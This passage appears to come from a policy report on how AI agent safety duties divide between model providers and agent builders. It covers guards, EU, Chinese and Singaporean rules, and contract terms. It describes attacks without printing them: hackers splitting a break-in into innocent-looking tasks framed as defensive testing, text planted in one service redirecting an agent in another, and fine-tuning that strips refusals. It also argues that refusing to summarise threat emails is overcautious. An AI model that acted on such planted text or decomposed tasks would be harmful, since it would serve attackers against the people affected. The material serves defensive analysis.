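OpenAI's detector had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers kept only passages it had flagged. It was therefore almost certain to catch them when they stood alone, but its good results among news texts are still informative. The test covered only hate speech and translation, so the same guards might do better or worse on weapons or self-harm.

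It is debatable whether a model should refuse such work. Chu and colleagues compare it to a human translator, whose professional code forbids translating material that could harm the public interest. But someone who receives a threat in a foreign language needs to understand it. If a customer emails a threat to the shop's staff, an agent that refuses to summarise the email hides the threat from the people in danger. The agent should pass the email to a person with a warning. Counting every translation of a hateful passage as a failure would push providers towards refusals that help nobody.

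The same researchers found that models produced far fewer harmful translations when told to check the material before starting. With this instruction, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful translations of the hateful passages fell from 100% to 28%. The other five models in that test, all fairly old, produced them less than 5% of the time. The models could evidently recognise the material but often translated it anyway unless told to check.

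### Harmless steps that add up

A man might ask an agent where a woman works, when her gym holds its evening classes and which path leads from the gym to her bus stop. Each question is ordinary, and the answers may all be public, but from them he can work out where and when she is likely to be alone. If a guard scores every step at 0.1 and its threshold is 0.5, it flags nothing. Averaging the scores doesn't help, because the average is also 0.1.

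People could split up a harmful task before agents existed, but they had to do most of the steps and combine the results themselves. An agent can do both. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about thirty organisations and broken into a few. The hackers had divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping with defensive testing.

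A guard has to assess the steps together to catch a plan like this. One way is Reflection AI's probe, which carries a running memory through a session. It would be much less useful if the attacker started a new session for every step. A provider that keeps records can search for patterns across one customer's sessions, but it has no record of steps the customer sent to a competitor's model.

An attack spread over several services is easier to detect if one piece of text gives it away. The example of the woman at the gym has no planted text, but AgentRedBench includes 50 scenarios in which text planted in one service leads the agent to do something harmful in another. These attacks worked on an unguarded Haiku 68% of the time. AgentRedGuard detected 88.2% of the planted texts, although it was trained only on attacks within a single service.

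### Different safeguards in the app and the interface

A provider's app may also have safeguards that its programming interface lacks. This difference became an issue before the American midterm elections of November 2026, when researchers put voters' Google searches to seven AI products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, from Innovating for the Public Good (2026), the nonprofit that commissioned the research. It judged that 5.9% could mislead someone, for instance into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten.

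NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026) that Anthropic had responded to a nonprofit's test by saying some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the web.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In its own tests with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, two Claude models searched the web 92% and 95% of the time. Developers who use the programming interface have to switch web search on. Without it, a model answers from its training data, which may contain the last election's deadlines.

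But if the results on the web were comparable, inactive safeguards can't explain much of Claude's error rate. A model that searches can also still be wrong, because it may repeat what it finds on an old page. A fair comparison would put the same questions to the same model through both routes on the same day.

The difference was clearer before the 2024 election. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* found that Meta's and Google's apps gave stock answers to voting questions that were accurate but not very informative. The same companies' programming interfaces had produced false information. Anthropic said at the time that it would add election safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve its programming interface later.

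A developer who gets a good answer in the provider's app therefore can't assume the agent will give the same one. To find out how the refund agent behaves, the shop's developer has to send test emails through the shop's program, with its real instructions and a harmless copy of its payment tool.

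## Which duties fall on the provider and which on the agent builder?

When a kitchenware shop's developer tests its refund agent, the shop will have to fix some of the faults, such as a missing limit on refunds. Other faults will be in the model, which only the provider can change. European law divides the duties in roughly the same way, making the provider responsible for the model and the builder responsible for the system made with it. The provider must also tell the builder enough about the model for the builder to meet its own duties.

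### What a provider must tell builders in the EU

Article 53 of the AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and to give part of that documentation to companies that want to build on it. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that this should let builders integrate the model safely and meet their own legal obligations. An annex to the Act sets the minimum contents:

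- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into;
- the provider's acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date and the means of distribution;
- the model's architecture and number of parameters;
- the inputs and outputs it handles, and their maximum size;
- how it works with outside software and hardware, and what a builder needs to integrate it;
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it.

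The Transparency chapter of the EU Code of Practice, which is separate from the Safety and Security chapter, turns these duties into a standard form. Each entry shows whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or builders. A provider that signs the chapter publishes contact details, gives builders the entries meant for them, and normally answers requests for other necessary information within 14 days. It also keeps old versions of the form for ten years after the model's release.

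The shop would learn from the minimum list how long an email the model can read, but not how often a planted instruction redirects it. The list also omits jailbreak tests, false refusals and safeguards that work in the provider's app but not through its programming interface. A builder can still ask for this information, because the Act requires the documentation to give it a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations". The provider may reply that some details are trade secrets, which the Act also protects.

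A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information, doesn't owe builders this documentation unless the model has systemic risk. If the shop downloaded a small open model, it would therefore have a weaker right to information and would have to set up all the screening itself.

### What the builder owes for its own system

The shop counts as the provider of an AI system under the AI Act even if it never sells the agent, because it puts the system into service under its own name. It is also the deployer. Its main duty is to design the agent so that customers know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The European Commission adopted its final guidelines on this and the Act's other transparency duties on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

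Whoever provides the system is also legally required to mark AI-generated output in a form that software can read. A small shop would probably need its supplier's help to do this, because it would struggle to develop a text watermark itself. According to a recital in the Act, the model's maker can build the marking into the model.

The shop would have much heavier duties if it used the same model to sort job applications. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, and the provider of such a system must manage its risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* that these rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for sectoral uses such as recruitment. The shop would also need a written agreement with its model supplier on the information and technical access the supplier will provide.

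These duties depend on how the builder uses the model, which the provider may not know. A provider can forbid high-risk uses in its terms, but the builder decides whether to run an agent on a folder of CVs.

### When altering a model makes a builder a provider

A builder who trains a model further can become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) base this on the computing power used. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the builder becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

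Many builders don't know how much that was. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that a builder who can't estimate the figure uses one of two fixed thresholds instead:

- one third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original model has systemic risk;
- one third of 10²³ operations (about 3.3 × 10²²) for other general-purpose models.

The shop would come nowhere near either. Suppose it trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 10,000 old emails of 500 tokens each, or 5 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

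6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (5 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations.

That is about 1/16,000 of the lower threshold. The shop could train the model on its emails every day for decades before the total reached that threshold.

A builder that does cross the threshold takes on duties only for its own changes. CMS gives the example of having to add to the original documentation. This limit is sensible because a company that adapts a model can't describe training data it has never had access to.

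The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures how much training a change takes rather than how dangerous the change is. O'Brien and colleagues found that a few hundred steps of further training can undo a model's safeguards. At the batch size they used for their longer attacks, that is roughly ten million tokens, or about twice what the shop used. Someone could therefore remove a model's refusals and publish the result while staying thousands of times below the threshold.

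A regulator might still have an argument against that person. Freshfields describes the underlying test as a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and removing safeguards could well change the risk. But the Commission's FAQ treats the compute figure as the dividing line, and a company could reasonably rely on it.

Builders can also become responsible for a model they never altered. Under the EU guidelines described in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, if a model's maker explicitly excludes the EU market, the maker's duties for the model pass to the builder who puts a system containing it on sale there. A start-up that downloads a model without reading the licence could therefore have to document a model it knows little about.

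The thresholds may also change. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reports that tens of models will probably soon pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which dates from 2023, and that the Commission hasn't committed to updating it. If the Commission raises it, the fallback threshold for models with systemic risk would presumably rise too.

### China's policy on agents

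China has begun to write policy specifically for AI agents. On 8 May 2026, its internet regulator and two other agencies issued Implementation Opinions on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation. Four parts of the Opinions are relevant to how duties are divided between the provider and the agent builder.

The Opinions call for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those it may make alone. The user keeps the right to know what the agent does and the final say over it. The shop might let its refund agent look up orders freely and pay refunds of up to $50 under a standing authorisation, but leave closing a customer's account to a person.

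Under the second part, which covers behaviour, developers are to build in rules and guardrails that keep agents within the law. The agencies also want to explore ways to make agents' actions verifiable and traceable in key settings, perhaps with a blockchain. For the shop, an ordinary log that nobody can secretly edit would be enough.

Under supply-chain security, the Opinions mention model access, API calls and extension tools. They propose sharing warnings along the chain, so that a builder learns of faults that others have found in a tool. This would help with the limited visibility that Neumann and Singh describe.

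The fourth part grades agents by where they are used and how much they could affect. In sensitive sectors, regulators decide which uses to permit and may require filing, testing and recalls. Low-risk office and entertainment agents are subject to self-assessment, reporting and supervision by the platforms that carry them. Our shop's agent is probably low-risk, though it handles payments.

The Opinions create few duties that a company could immediately breach, since most items direct agencies to develop, study or explore something. The Opinions also promote agents, and the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) cites an earlier government target of more than 70% adoption of agents and similar applications by 2027. The Opinions largely leave companies to divide responsibilities by private agreement,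 asking platforms and service providers to write user agreements that clearly define each side's rights and responsibilities.

More practical advice followed on 1 July, when the standards committee TC260 published security guidelines for deploying and using agents. They cover assessing, deploying, running and retiring an agent, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Digital Policy Alert lists their audience as organisations that deploy or use agents, so they mainly address the builder. TC260 had allowed about two weeks for public comment, and that summer it consulted for another two weeks on security requirements for agents that interact.

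In September the same committee, TC260, set out the division more fully in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework has separate guidance for developing models, building applications, running them and using them, plus an appendix on managing the risks of agents. It also identifies weaknesses in the safeguards of both closed and open models. The vendor of a closed model designs the safeguards alone, so users can't adjust them and outsiders can hardly audit them, and they may handle particular situations badly. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards and nobody can repair every copy.

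The framework isn't mandatory, but an academic interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an official of the internet regulator's data centre said that regular professional testing of guardrails was still missing and urgently needed.

### Singapore starts with the organisation that uses the agent

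Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Under its four parts, an organisation should assess the risks in advance and limit what the agent can reach; make named people accountable and decide where they must approve an action; apply technical controls throughout the agent's life; and give users the information and training they need to use the agent responsibly.

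A note on the University of Hong Kong's website describes China's approach as top-down, with 19 priority areas of use, and Singapore's as bottom-up. The Chinese Opinions and the Singaporean framework share many measures, including limits on permissions and human approval for important decisions. But the Opinions mostly assign work to ministries, standards bodies and industry, while the framework sets out tasks that a manager could assign to staff. The shop's developer would therefore find the framework more useful. However, it is a voluntary guide for users of agents, so it gives them no right to demand test results that a provider won't share.

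### How contracts move responsibility

A small builder can't negotiate with a large provider, so in practice the provider's standard terms settle much of what the law leaves open, mainly through four kinds of clause.

Under a usage policy, the builder promises not to use the model for certain purposes. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found 127 different restrictions. Anthropic's policy listed 69 prohibited uses and the start-up Writer's listed 14. Only 7 of the 30 explicitly mentioned weapons, though a general ban on illegal use would cover most of the same uses. Because policies differ, a builder who switches models may breach the new contract by continuing a use that the old one permitted.

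These policies are also hard to enforce. Klyman found that developers alone decide what is acceptable and rarely disclose how they apply their rules. The AI Act requires a provider to tell builders about its policy but doesn't require the provider to enforce it. China's 2023 rules go further by requiring providers to warn, restrict or suspend users who break the law.

Standard terms published between 2023 and 2025 contained very limited warranties, or promises about the product. OpenAI promised in its business terms that the service would broadly match its documentation, while Anthropic offered its service "as is" in its commercial terms. Both left the agent builder, as their customer, to check the model's answers before relying on them. That condition is hard to meet when an agent emails the builder's own customers and nobody reads the replies before they are sent.

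OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all offered business customers an indemnity, a promise to defend them and cover their legal costs and damages, against claims that a model's output infringes copyright. OpenAI's indemnity lapsed if the customer had switched off or ignored its filters and safety features, and Microsoft's required customers of its hosted OpenAI models to use specified safeguards. Such conditions can do more for safety than a long list of forbidden uses, because a builder who turns off a filter can lose the indemnity. But these indemnities were for intellectual property claims and didn't cover a false accusation, bad advice about self-harm or a refund to the wrong person.

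Agent builders also indemnify providers. OpenAI's 2023 business terms required customers to cover claims related to any application they built. If the refund agent insulted a shopper who then sued OpenAI, the shop could have had to pay for OpenAI's defence.

Finally, the provider can suspend or terminate the account, which stops a dangerous agent within minutes but also cuts off the shop's customers.

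OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms both generally capped the provider's liability at the fees the customer had paid over the previous twelve months. Under that cap, a shop that spends $50 a month could recover at most $600, even if a fault in the model led its agent to pay out $20,000 in false refunds.

A contract binds only those who sign it, so none of this limits the rights of a customer or bystander whom the agent harms. In the airline case described earlier, the passenger recovered the money from the airline, which then had to bear the loss or pursue its supplier. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps remain in liability for agents, especially for model developers.

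The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A person who suffers physical injury or medically recognised psychological harm from a defective system can claim against its manufacturer and against the maker of a defective component, which would normally include the model. A contract can't exclude that liability. The directive would help the family of someone whom a chatbot encouraged to commit suicide, but it doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as a misdirected refund.

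### The case for duties upstream

The best argument for putting duties on the provider is that only the provider can do some of the work, such as filtering the training data, retraining a closed model, and comparing suspicious requests from thousands of customers. The provider can also afford experts. An agent builder with one developer won't hire a virologist to find out whether the model gives useful help with pathogens, and shouldn't have to.

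A fix by the provider also reaches many products at once. Suppose 10,000 builders use a model with a weakness that each could patch in 20 hours. Patching it separately would take them 200,000 hours in total, and some would never hear about the weakness. The provider could spend 5,000 hours on a fix and still save nearly all of that effort.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that one fix suits everyone. A stricter filter that protects a school's homework helper may make a hospital's records system unusable. TC260 raises a similar concern, that closed models' safeguards may not account for particular situations. Providers can offer settings that builders can adjust, but this shifts part of the responsibility back to the builders.

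### The case for duties downstream

Builders know what the agent is for and decide what it can access. A Frontier Model Forum issue brief on agent security observes that the possible damage from a failure grows with the trust and permissions a user has granted. For example, an agent that can only draft replies can embarrass a shop, but access to a payment tool would let it empty the shop's account.

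A provider can't judge those permissions from outside. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. The payment company will accept the shop's login whether or not the refund is correct. The point is right, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in telling customers that security is partly their job.

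Governments also expect a lot from the organisation that runs the agent. In May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on agents. According to CyberScoop's *US government, allies publish guidance on how to safely deploy AI agents*, the agencies warned that most organisations give agents far more access than they can safely monitor or control. The agencies recommend that people approve high-impact actions, and that the system's designers, rather than the agent, decide which actions those are. According to DIGIT, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre recommends named people responsible for what an agent does in higher-risk uses, and a sandbox that limits what it can connect to.

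Many builders don't do this work. Russo and Choi (2026), in *Governing agentic AI*, looked at 31 organisations that reported on their practices under a voluntary international scheme. Of the 26 that build or use agents, 20 described specific ways to identify the risks, but only 8 assessed the whole system, including its tools, data, memory and connections. Because these organisations volunteered to report, the average builder probably does less. But one of them was a tiny firm that checks what each tool could do without human action, so the work doesn't require a large compliance department.

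Neither argument covers every harm. Instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous whichever product they come from, so the provider should be responsible for preventing them. Whether a refund is correct depends on one shop's order records, so the shop should be responsible for checking it. Fraud and self-harm are in between, since the provider can train a model to recognise warning signs, while the builder knows whether it is running a counselling service or a cookware shop. Both need duties for these harms, and somebody has to write down who does what, because otherwise each company can easily assume that the other has done a shared task.

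### Can a rule on one company weaken the other's effort?

How the duties are divided also affects how much each company chooses to do. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) mathematically models a provider, a specialist who adapts its technology, and a regulator. In the model, a weak safety standard imposed only on the specialist can make the final product less safe than no standard. Well-chosen standards for both companies can make the product safer and leave both companies better off.

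A much simpler game than theirs shows how this can happen. Let the provider put in safety effort *p* and the builder *b*, so that the product's safety is *p* + *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and each company earns 4 for every unit of safety, whoever supplied it. Effort gets more expensive the more a company does, so it costs *p*² or *b*². Each company's profit is therefore

4(*p* + *b*) − (its own effort)².

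With no rule, each company does best with an effort of 2, and the provider earns 12. Suppose a regulator requires the builder to ensure that the finished product reaches 3.5. The provider moves first and knows that the builder must make up any shortfall. If the provider does nothing, it now earns more, 4 × 3.5 = 14.

| Rule | Provider's effort | Builder's effort | Product's safety | Provider's profit | Builder's profit |
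|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 | 12 |
| Builder must bring the product to 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14 | 1.75 |
| Each must put in at least 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 15 |

The weak rule cuts safety from 4 to 3.5 and shifts all the work to the builder. The rule that covers both companies raises safety to 6, and both earn more. They wouldn't reach this level without the rule, because each could raise its profit by cutting its effort back to 2 while the other maintained its effort.

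The result depends heavily on the assumption that one company's effort can replace the other's. Sometimes it can, as when a builder adds a guard classifier to make up for weak refusals. But a shop that builds an agent on a closed model can't remove the model's knowledge of virology, and the provider can't find out whether a customer's saucepan arrived broken. Where each company's safeguard is useless without the other's, a provider that does nothing leaves the builder unable to comply, so the provider loses the sale.

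Real providers serve thousands of builders and have a reputation to protect, so OpenAI is unlikely to drop refusal training just because one country regulates builders. Smaller providers that publish weights and earn little from each builder have less to lose. The simple game also assumes that the provider can predict the builder's response and that the builder obeys the rule, which a nudify start-up in an offshore jurisdiction may not. I know of no measurement of how providers changed their safety work after a rule that bound only builders, so I would treat the finding as a warning about how to design rules.

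That warning applies to the EU's ban on sexual images more than to most rules. The ban binds whoever offers the system but probably not a company that only publishes a model's weights, so that company can leave the safeguards to others. Unlike the weak rule in the example, the ban sets a high standard and carries large fines. Still, an app developer can't easily make up for an image model whose maker never filtered its training data.

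### The refund agent, safeguard by safeguard

The table assigns each safeguard to the company that can operate it, or to both if each holds part of what is needed. These assignments apply if the shop uses a closed model through the provider's API. The evidence matters because neither company can see inside the other's part of the system.

| Safeguard | Who is responsible | Evidence the provider should hold | Evidence the shop should hold |
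|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Provider | Test results by subject and language, through the interface, with false refusals | Results of a few harmful and harmless test emails |
| Screening emails and replies | Both | What its classifiers cover, whether they are on by default, and their error rates | Its filter settings, and a sample of blocked emails that a person has checked |
| Resisting instructions hidden in emails | Both | Results of prompt injection tests with tools switched on | Tests with planted instructions, run on a harmless copy of the payment tool |
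| Limiting the amount and destination of refunds | Shop | Documentation of how the model makes tool requests | The rule in its program, and a log that matches each refund to the original payment |
| Approval of large or unusual refunds | Shop | None | The name of the person who approves them, and a record of each decision |
| Limiting access to customer records | Shop | How long it keeps the data it receives, and who can read it | A list of the agent's permissions and the date of the last review |
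| Telling customers that they are dealing with AI | Shop | None | A copy of the notice in the emails |
| Responding to threats or signs of distress | Both | Test results for such messages | A rule that sends these emails to a person, with the response times |
| Stopping misuse | Both | Records of flags, suspensions and appeals | A way to block one sender without shutting down the agent |
| Handling model updates | Both | Dated notices of changes, with new test results | The model version in use, and the same test emails run again after each change |
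| Reporting faults and incidents | Both | A monitored contact address, and records of when it warned builders | Logs of emails, tool requests and payments, and the provider's contact details |

Most of the shop's entries take little work. A refund limit is a few lines of code, and the shop can reuse fifty saved test emails for years. The provider's entries take far more work, but it needs to produce most of them only once for all its customers. The shop can't force the provider to hand them over in full, so it is worth paying a little more for one that publishes its prompt injection results or sends them within 14 days of a request.

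Suppose a customer writes "pay the refund to my cousin's card" and the agent sends $60 to the wrong account. The shop's log shows the email, the model's tool request and the payment. If the shop's program never compared the card with the one used for the original payment, the shop made a mistake. If the shop's instructions also told the model to refund only the original card, the model failed too, and the provider's test results would show whether such failures are common. Either way, the shop would probably lose the $60, but it would know to add the missing check to its own program, since changing providers wouldn't add it.
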